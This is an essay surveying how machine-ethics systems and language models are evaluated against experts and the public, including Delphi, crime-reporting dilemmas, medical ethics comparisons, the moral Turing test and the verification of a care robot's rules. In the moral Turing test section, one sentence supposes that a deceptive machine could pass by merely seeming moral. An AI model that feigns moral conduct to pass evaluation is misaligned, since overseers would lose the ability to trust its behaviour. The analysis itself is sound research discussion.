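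Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reply that a program that calls an action wrong is prescribing, whatever its developers intended. They also argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, so an average of present opinions can't replace it. Some of Delphi's answers concerned prudence rather than morality, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy.

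Their main objection concerns how people will use Delphi's answers. The output doesn't show whether "It's wrong" is meant as advice or as a prediction of what most crowdworkers would say, and a correct prediction can still be bad advice.

Delphi's developers found the same ambiguity when they reassessed the system in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. It rejected 1.3% of statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", but only 0.2% when they changed "have" to "should have". Some of the original rejections may therefore reflect the fact that groups such as poor people are denied these rights in practice, rather than a view that they should be.

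On new examples, crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. But the crowdworkers saw each answer and judged whether it was plausible, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a verdict someone gave independently. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

### Three questions about one crime

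A simple way to remove the ambiguity is to ask for the two kinds of answer separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does this with cases in which someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault. The researchers put three questions to six language models:

- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

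The offender was a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each crime had four levels of severity. For fraud, these ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a departmental budget by $20,000. Each combination had 27 versions, for a total of 432 prompts per question and 1,296 in all. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a version of Qwen3, all from 2025 or earlier.

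On average, the models answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked what is right or what they would do themselves, but only about half the time when asked what people would do. For all three questions, they favoured reporting more often for serious crimes and less often for friends and relatives. But a close relationship affected their predictions of what people would do far more than their judgments of what is right.

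In one case, the witness's best friend is breaking into a home to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. But it predicted that people wouldn't report him, because loyalty may override the impulse to do so. The researchers counted moral words in all the models' explanations and found that words about loyalty were more common when the models predicted what people would do than when they explained what is right. The models' explanations of their own decisions resembled their explanations of what is right.

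So a single system can give different prescriptive and descriptive answers to the same case, which Delphi could not do. It also separates the two better than Moral Coppélia did with its single sum. When these models had to make the decision themselves, they followed the prescriptive answer.

The researchers argue that this is a problem because such advice may seem detached from how people live. They also argue that giving loyalty little weight is culturally selective, because in parts of East and South Asia a person's duties depend more on relationships. The second point deserves attention, but it is an objection to the models' judgments of what is right. If a sister has a duty to protect her brother, the answer to "Is it right to report it?" should change, and so should the decision. A gap between what a model predicts and what it decides is not a fault in itself. Without one, a model would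 decide not to report a burglary whenever it predicted that most people would not report it.

### What the three questions measure

The wording of the questions limits what the percentages mean. "Is it right to report it?" is about whether reporting is acceptable, so someone could answer "yes" and also think silence is acceptable. "Do people report it?" allows only "yes" or "no", so the answers don't forecast how many people report. A model that estimated a 40% reporting rate in every case could reasonably answer "no" every time, giving a percentage of zero.

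The third question has a more serious flaw. In the prompts, the offender is "their best friend", meaning the friend of the person who witnessed the crime, but the model is then asked what "you" do. On a literal reading, the model has no tie to the offender, so loyalty gives it no reason to stay silent. Changing "their" to "your" would be a simple way to check whether the models put fairness above loyalty.

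Four people judged 80 of the cases as a check on the models' predictions of human behaviour. The models ranked the cases in much the same order as these judges, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.98. Their reporting rates differed from the judges' by about 25 percentage points on average, according to the figures for individual models (the main text gives 23). But the judges decided whether each case *should* be reported, which is the wrong standard for testing predictions of what people would do, so the accuracy of the predictions remains unknown.

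The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open language model, to see whether post-training explains the pattern. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. All four versions made decisions that were closer to their judgments of what is right than to their predictions of what people would do, but the rates varied considerably. One version called reporting right in 84% of cases, predicted that people would report in 11%, and said it would report in 53%. Another called reporting right in 58% of cases and predicted that people would report in 75%. The comparison can't show that post-training causes the pattern, because all four versions had been through it. Showing that would require a version from before that stage.

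A model's own choices can also differ from both people's choices and the German commission's rules. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to many models and measured how much each feature raised a character's chance of being saved. Being young rather than old raised it by about 0.5 among human visitors and by 0.2 for most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family. Those models were closer to the commission's rule against considering age, but they favoured women, which the commission also prohibits, about as much as the visitors did. They also favoured pedestrians over passengers by more than 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the visitors.

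### Comparisons with doctors

The main recent studies in medicine compare language models with practising doctors, so they can't show whether the models would reach a clinical ethics committee's verdicts. The natural test of that would be to give the models cases that a committee had already decided.

In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), three models wrote 1,248 questions about ethically ambiguous situations and answered them all, and 12 doctors answered a random tenth. Doctors agreed with the models about as often as they agreed with one another (57.9% and 55.9% of the time). The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, so someone who has one model's answer is less likely to get a different view from a second model than from a doctor.

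In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) used clearer questions, in the form of 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. They compared the models' answers with the majority answer of five doctors, who agreed well with one another. ChatGPT matched the majority in 27 cases, Llama in 26 and Gemini in 22. After the researchers improved the prompts, the figures rose to 39, 40 and 38, respectively.

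The rise shows less than it seems to, because Mugu and colleagues refined the prompts on the same 44 cases and stopped when they could remove no more disagreements. In one example, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered "yes" when asked whether the surgeon can proceed, because surgery was in the girl's best interest. It answered "no" when the revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed". The new wording pointed to the consideration that decides the case, so a person had again done part of the moral reasoning while preparing the input, this time in English instead of numbers.

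### Fixed verdicts and balanced reasons

The most detailed comparison, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), tests doctors and models on 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Twenty-five American doctors answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. Yet a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided the doctors.

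Chandak and colleagues are right that one model's repeated answers don't reproduce the spread of opinion among doctors. But ten answers from one model should be compared with ten answers from one doctor. That doctor might well be consistent too, since participants in the kidney studies mostly repeated their own answers even on hard pairs. The prompts also asked each model what it would recommend as a doctor, not how doctors would split. The lack of variation is still a practical worry, because a hospital that relies on one model gives all its patients the same adviser, while patients who see a doctor can go to another one.

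To explain the recommendations, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of the four principles of principlism. They then fitted a weighted sum to the choices, much as other researchers had done with the Moral Machine. The doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. Eight of the models gave it a weight within the range seen among individual doctors. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave it only 6% to 13%.

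These weights depend on the tags. When other doctors retagged the options without seeing the original tags, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags. With the new tags, three of those four models were still the furthest from the doctors, but only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles. A language model can answer a case that nobody has encoded, but researchers still have to encode the case to find out which principles its answers favour.

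The models' explanations were more even-handed than their recommendations. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values, counting those for and against the recommendation equally. Two models could therefore discuss the same considerations and recommend opposite treatments. A reader who saw only one explanation might find it thorough and never learn that the decision was close.

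### Readers who prefer the machine's advice

Studies that ask people to rate advice measure something different from agreement on the verdict. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. GPT-4 wrote advice on each dilemma after seeing one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style. Readers who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 57% of the time.

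| Readers | Share of choices favouring GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |

Only the first figure differs clearly from an even split. Eleven experts took part in this comparison, too few to rule out a moderate preference for either adviser.

Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful. That question suits a newspaper column, but readers can find advice useful because it is clear, kind or complete, even if its conclusion is wrong. Knowing the source also affected readers' choices. In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. The figure was 53.2% among those who read both replies with the sources labelled, and 46.3% among those who read them unlabelled.

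Specialists in medical ethics have been more reserved. Mugu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a panel of experts assessed GPT-4's responses to eight cases for depth of reasoning, openness to other views and sensitivity to nuance. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno replied to that study in *Large language models in medical ethics*, whose subtitle describes the models as "useful but not expert".

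### New exceptions and familiar cases

Unlike the program in the queue study, language models can at least respond to a reason that nobody has listed. Zhijing Jin and colleagues published an early test of how well they do so, MoralExceptQA, in 2022. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *MoCa* as a challenge set for three categories of social norm, including the rule against jumping a queue.

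Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi on 259 situations made by adding context to simpler ones. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be okay, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. When an added detail changed people's judgments, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by a similar amount. It did this without anyone having written an exception for children or bears, which is an advantage over a stored list. This suggests that the queue program's inability to handle a twenty-sixth excuse was a limit of the program and not of the task.

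A model can get the direction right and still give the wrong verdict. Nie and colleagues took 62 moral stories from psychology experiments, many of which differed only in details such as whether a death was a means or a side effect. They asked 25 people about each story and labelled it "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", with "ambiguous" meaning that between 40% and 60% said "yes". GPT-4 matched the label for 41.9% of the stories and Delphi for 22.6%. But 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. These results are from 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since, but the baseline still shows how easily a system that looks for a verdict can miss that people are divided.

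A more recent experiment found a different kind of error. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports that when researchers at Mount Sinai in New York and Rabin Medical Center in Israel changed the details of well-known medical ethics cases, the models sometimes still gave the answer to the familiar version. According to Mind Matters (2025), the researchers ran each question ten times on seven models to distinguish repeated mistakes from one-off slips.

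Suppose a textbook case about a refused blood transfusion is changed so that the patient agrees to it. A model that misses the change will discuss whether to respect a refusal that never happened. Its principles may be sound and its reasoning valid, but it has the facts of the case wrong. Describing cases in ordinary language is convenient, but it allows an error that a doctor filling in MedEthEx's scores by hand would be unlikely to make.

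### Giving the verdict to a logic program

One response is to divide the work, so that a language model reads the case and a logic program helps to decide it. Jiang and colleagues built a system of this kind, Delphi-Hybrid, after finding that Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make, particularly on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It works in four steps:

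1. GPT-3 rewords the description, and a parser splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. COMET, a language model trained on common-sense knowledge, infers facts that the description implies, such as that someone kills a bear.
3. Delphi judges the description, the rewordings and the parts. A set of ten rules, such as "do not kill", adds further judgments. The rules come from Bernard Gert, the critic of principlism.
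4. The program marks pairs of judgments that contradict each other, and a solver looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Computer scientists call this kind of problem maximum satisfiability, or MAX-SAT.

In one example, Delphi's judgment of "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral, but its judgments of two rewordings were negative. The judgments from the rule against killing were also negative. The solver discarded the neutral judgment as inconsistent with the others, and the final verdict was negative. A reader can check the graph to see which judgments conflicted and why the verdict came out as it did.

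The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult questions that users had put to Delphi's public website, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary examples. This is a small gain for the added complexity. The hybrid also still uses Delphi's verdicts among its inputs, so a prejudice that affects all of them can determine the outcome unless one of the ten rules counteracts it.

A stricter design would let the language model supply only the facts and leave the decision to a program such as MedEthEx. Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. If the language model reads the refusal as fully autonomous, accepting it scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again to change the patient's mind. The first clause of MedEthEx's rule then applies, and the program accepts the refusal. The result still depends on the model's reading of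 the patient, but a doctor can check the score, the clause and the conclusion separately, and the program will always treat the same scores in the same way. A chatbot's stated reasons offer no such guarantee, because they may not be what produced its recommendation.

Now suppose the language model wrongly infers from the word "religious" that the patient's family is putting pressure on him. The autonomy advantage falls to 2, so the first clause no longer applies. Trying again now scores 4 higher on non-maleficence and 2 lower on autonomy, which satisfies the third clause, so the program advises the doctor to challenge him. The logic is still correct, and a proof that the program follows its rules would still hold, because the only mistake is in one number that the language model produced.

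A developer can catch some of these errors by running several rewordings of the case through the language model and sending the case to a person if the scores differ. This works when a misreading depends on the phrasing, but not when the model matches every version to a familiar story and fills in the same wrong fact, as may happen with the altered textbook cases. The scores then agree, and only someone who has read the case or talked to the patient will notice that they are wrong.

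## What agreement with experts or with the public can show

Most of the results so far show that a program's answers match those of experts or the public. The value of a match depends on how reliable those people are, and on how easily a program could give the same answers for bad reasons.

### How researchers have evaluated these systems

Tolmeijer and colleagues separate tests, which compare a program's output with an outside standard, from proofs, which establish that the program meets a stated specification. Their table has 50 entries, slightly more than the number of systems. A count of the table gives these totals:

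| Evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Test only | 15 |
| Proof only | 9 |
| Test and proof | 1 |
| Informal, such as a few worked examples | 14 |
| None | 11 |

Of the 16 tests, six used experts as the standard, seven used ordinary people (one used both) and four used laws. Three of the expert tests evaluated MedEthEx, GenEth, and Pontier and Hoorn's weighted-duty reasoner. The law is a narrower standard than the other two because it doesn't cover most everyday morality; lying, for example, is usually legal.

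Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, compared ten systems and listed three as having user studies. Tolmeijer and colleagues list one of the three, HERA, as having no evaluation, so the count depends partly on what the reviewer accepts as an evaluation. Nallur found that researchers most often evaluate a system by running it on a dilemma, usually the trolley problem.

No newer count of tested and untested systems seems to exist. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed agents that learn from rewards and found that different teams rarely used the same test setting. In two of the reviewed papers, an agent learned to play a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Researchers generally compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics. Beating such an agent shows that the ethical part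 has an effect, but not that it works better than one based on a rival theory.

Tests of language models have a related weakness. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) cites Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers on the ethics of these models. The vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, so the models didn't have to identify them.

### The reliability of experts

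A majority can be mistaken or self-serving, which is one reason to ask ethicists instead. Ethicists have also spent years on arguments that most people never meet. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, cite some evidence that philosophical training is associated with better reasoning. Philosophers did better than others on short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments. Experts also agree about many ordinary cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that extreme dilemmas are rare in most domains, so a machine that handles only ordinary situations can often rely on a wide consensus.

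But being good at arguments is different from having reliable reactions to cases. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) say that philosophers' moral intuitions count as expert only if they differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the second condition on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other would have a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die, but the numbers were equivalent. A second scenario, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. The table shows how many people chose the gamble in the first scenario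 they saw, with both scenarios combined.

| Participants | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

The order of the cases also affected the ratings. Participants rated flipping the trolley switch from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average was 3.2 (slightly good) when the switch came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone in front of a runaway boxcar. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same if they saw the switch first, and 56% did so if they saw it second.

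Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion.

This is a serious problem for scoring a program against experts. The two wordings of the disease scenario contain the same numbers, so someone encoding them would enter the same case twice. A program that always took the gamble would agree with 79% of the philosophers after one wording and 32% after the other.

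One reply is that the two wordings mean different things. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should then have produced the same pattern in the second scenario each person saw, but answers to that scenario moved towards an even split. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

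Another reply is that training protects philosophers from such effects in their own field. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, suggests that this "expertise defense" may only have postponed the challenge, since later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

A better reply is that these are puzzle cases, which philosophers discuss because the considerations are finely balanced. The participants also answered alone, whereas a hospital ethics committee discusses a case before giving its advice. The experiment doesn't show whether a committee would change its mind about a Jehovah's Witness because of the case it heard just before, and nobody tested the panels whose verdicts trained MedEthEx or METHAD for this effect.

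The order of the cases affected the philosophers' general principles less than their verdicts. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, 59% of the philosophers said yes after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. It would still be risky to rely on asking experts for rules instead of verdicts, because in the pair's earlier study order shifted philosophers' support for the same principle from 62% to 46%. A simpler precaution is to give each wording and each order to half of a panel, and to train a program only on verdicts that stay the same across them.

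### The reliability of the public

Agreement with the public also matters because ordinary people have to live with the machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that an ethical machine will be useless if its users don't accept it. For many everyday norms, ordinary people are also the best available experts. For example, whether someone may skip the queue to replace a dropped spoon depends on an understanding among the people who queue, which a philosopher knows no better than they do.

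However, the other academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment were about as easy to sway as the philosophers, and there is little reason to expect the general public to do better. Public answers also include prejudices. For example, Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare people who were fit or of high status.

Tolmeijer and colleagues list three problems for anyone who wants to build on public opinion: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Combining them is difficult because the majority's answers to separate questions can lead to a decision that most people reject. Suppose everyone agrees that a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal only if the patient is both confused and in danger. A third of the public thinks a certain patient is both, a third thinks he is only confused, and a third thinks he is only in danger. Two thirds then think he is confused,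 and two thirds think he is in danger, so a program that took the majority's answer to each question would challenge his refusal. A program trained on the public's verdicts would not, because only a third of the public would challenge it.

Measurement is difficult because people may not do what they say they would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought students into a laboratory with two cages connected to a shock machine. In 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Of another 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it.

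All the students had also answered ten hypothetical trolley-type dilemmas. Those answers helped predict what the second group said about the mice but didn't significantly predict what the first group did.

The difference between 16% and 34% is the sounder result. The result about prediction has drawn a good deal of criticism. Bostyn and Roets (2019) concede in their reply that although only one of the two links was statistically significant, the difference between them was not, and the study was too small to test it well. A difference in timing could also have contributed. The students who only read about the mice did so after finishing the ten dilemmas, while the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later, and people may be more consistent with answers they have just given. On average, the students in the laboratory were 55% sure that no shock would follow, although Bostyn and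 colleagues found that taking these doubts into account didn't change the results.

Later experiments found a link between hypothetical judgments and behavior. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether a real electric shock would go to two people or to a third person instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. A program that encodes only the number of people on each side would give the same answer both times, so to predict these switches it would also have to encode who had already been shocked.

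A model fitted to questionnaires is therefore a model of what people say, and predicting conduct requires data on conduct. Whether a prescriptive model should be guided by people's stated judgments or by their conduct is less clear. People may act worse than they judge because they are frightened or selfish. But some of those who said on the questionnaire that they would leave the five mice to suffer might have changed their minds once they saw the cages, and their later judgment could be the wiser one.

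### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing suggested judging a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner can distinguish its written answers from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which limits the conversation to morality. Because a machine could fail this test by being noticeably better than people, they also considered a version in which a judge compares descriptions of a human's and a machine's actions and says which of them acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it significantly more often than the human. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test doesn't require the machine to imitate a person and counts only matching answers.

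Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that matching people's answers doesn't show that a machine's reasoning is sound. A test of imitation also rewards a machine for seeming moral, which even a deceptive machine could do.

A program could match the ethicists' answers in Pontier and Hoorn's six cases of refused treatment without any rules about autonomy, harm or benefit. The ethicists accepted the refusal in three cases, two based on religious beliefs and one on false rumours. A program that accepted a refusal whenever the description contained the word "religious" or "rumours", and otherwise told the doctor to try again, would get all six right. But it would also accept a refusal based on a false rumour from a patient who would die without treatment, although his refusal would be no better informed than that of the patient with the passing virus.

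We can judge people largely by their answers and conduct because we already know a lot about how people think. If a nurse handles five refusals sensibly, we can expect her to notice when the sixth patient is in much greater danger. We would need separate evidence to expect the same of a program.

### What six correct answers prove

A program that chooses between two options by tossing a coin has a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of getting six out of six cases right. A perfect score is therefore decent evidence that a program fixed in advance does better than chance.

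A perfect score on six cases is weak evidence that a program will do well on others. A program that is right 70% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all six right (0.7⁶), and one that is right 90% of the time has a 53% chance. Even a program with 61% accuracy would do it about once in 20 attempts. If researchers use that one-in-20 chance as the threshold, they would need 29 correct answers in a row on new cases to reject a true accuracy of 90%, and 59 to reject 95%. An adviser that was wrong about one in 20 refusals of treatment by competent patients would still be dangerous.

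The figure of 1 in 64 is also correct only if nobody adjusted the program to fit the answers. Pontier and Hoorn could choose three weights and the size of a bonus for full autonomy. With their scores for the six cases and no negative weights, changing the weights alone can produce 11 of the 64 possible sets of answers. Changing the bonus as well raises this to 14. If the ethicists had tossed a coin for each verdict, there would have been a 22% chance that some setting matched all six. Even 22% is too low, because Pontier and Hoorn could have attached the bonus to a different feature if a different case had failed.

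Coin tossing may also be the wrong baseline for judging a model's score. MoralDM got 11 of Ritov and Baron's 12 scenarios right. The chance of doing at least that well by tossing a coin is 13 in 4,096, but a rule of always doing nothing gets all 12 right.

More data helps only if the answers are stable, and participants in the kidney studies sometimes reversed their own choices.

### Verification and validation

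Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to rely on verification instead of a moral Turing test. Verification means checking that a program does what its specification says, which requires a design that people can inspect. It can catch mistakes that testing the program on a handful of dilemmas would miss. Nallur describes a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's laws by giving each kind of violation a negative value, and points out that a single typo in those values could have reversed its priorities. But verification can be slow, and in another project, checking four properties of an unmanned aircraft took four days.

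Validation means checking whether the specification itself is right, which it wasn't for the smart home that would not evacuate. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, carried out both verification and validation on a small example adapted from MedEthEx. A care robot brings medicine to a competent adult, who refuses it. The robot rates her mental state and the severity of her condition, and derives a level of risk from the two ratings. At low risk it accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately.

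| Severity | Good mental state | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | Accept | Try later | Try now |
| High | Try later | Try now | Try now |

To verify the model, Dyoub and Lisi turned its rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions, bars stand for rules, and markers move as the rules apply. They used it to look for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules, and found none.

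The robot's model then failed validation twice. Dyoub and Lisi first compared it with a reference model that they had discussed with experts in the field. The reference model included a third factor that the robot's rules ignored, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. After adding this factor, they checked the numbers. The strength of a rule's conclusion is the lowest value among its conditions multiplied by the rule's certainty factor. One check concerned a patient with a moderately severe condition (0.9), a good mental state (0.8) and moderate long-term consequences (0.8). The experts required "try again later" to score above 0.70. The rule for low risk gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which Dyoub and Lisi report as the final value, so the model fails this check.

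The error seems to be in the standard. Under the paper's own formula, the second rule should also multiply the result by its factor of 0.8, which lowers it to 0.51. Even if the robot were completely certain about all three facts, the result could not exceed 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reference model contains the same two rules with the same factors, so it does not meet its own standard either.

Neither verification nor validation caught what is probably the most important mistake. If the patient's condition is severe, the robot never accepts her refusal, however clear her mind is. The ethicists behind MedEthEx would accept such a refusal if it was fully autonomous. The rule passed verification because it is consistent with the other rules, and it passed validation because the reference model contains it too. With the added factor, the robot accepts even fewer refusals, because the long-term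 consequences must also be low. Dyoub and Lisi write that such a reference model can come from domain experts, the general public or the law. Validation against such a model is therefore another test of agreement, and it can't correct mistakes made by the people who set the standard.
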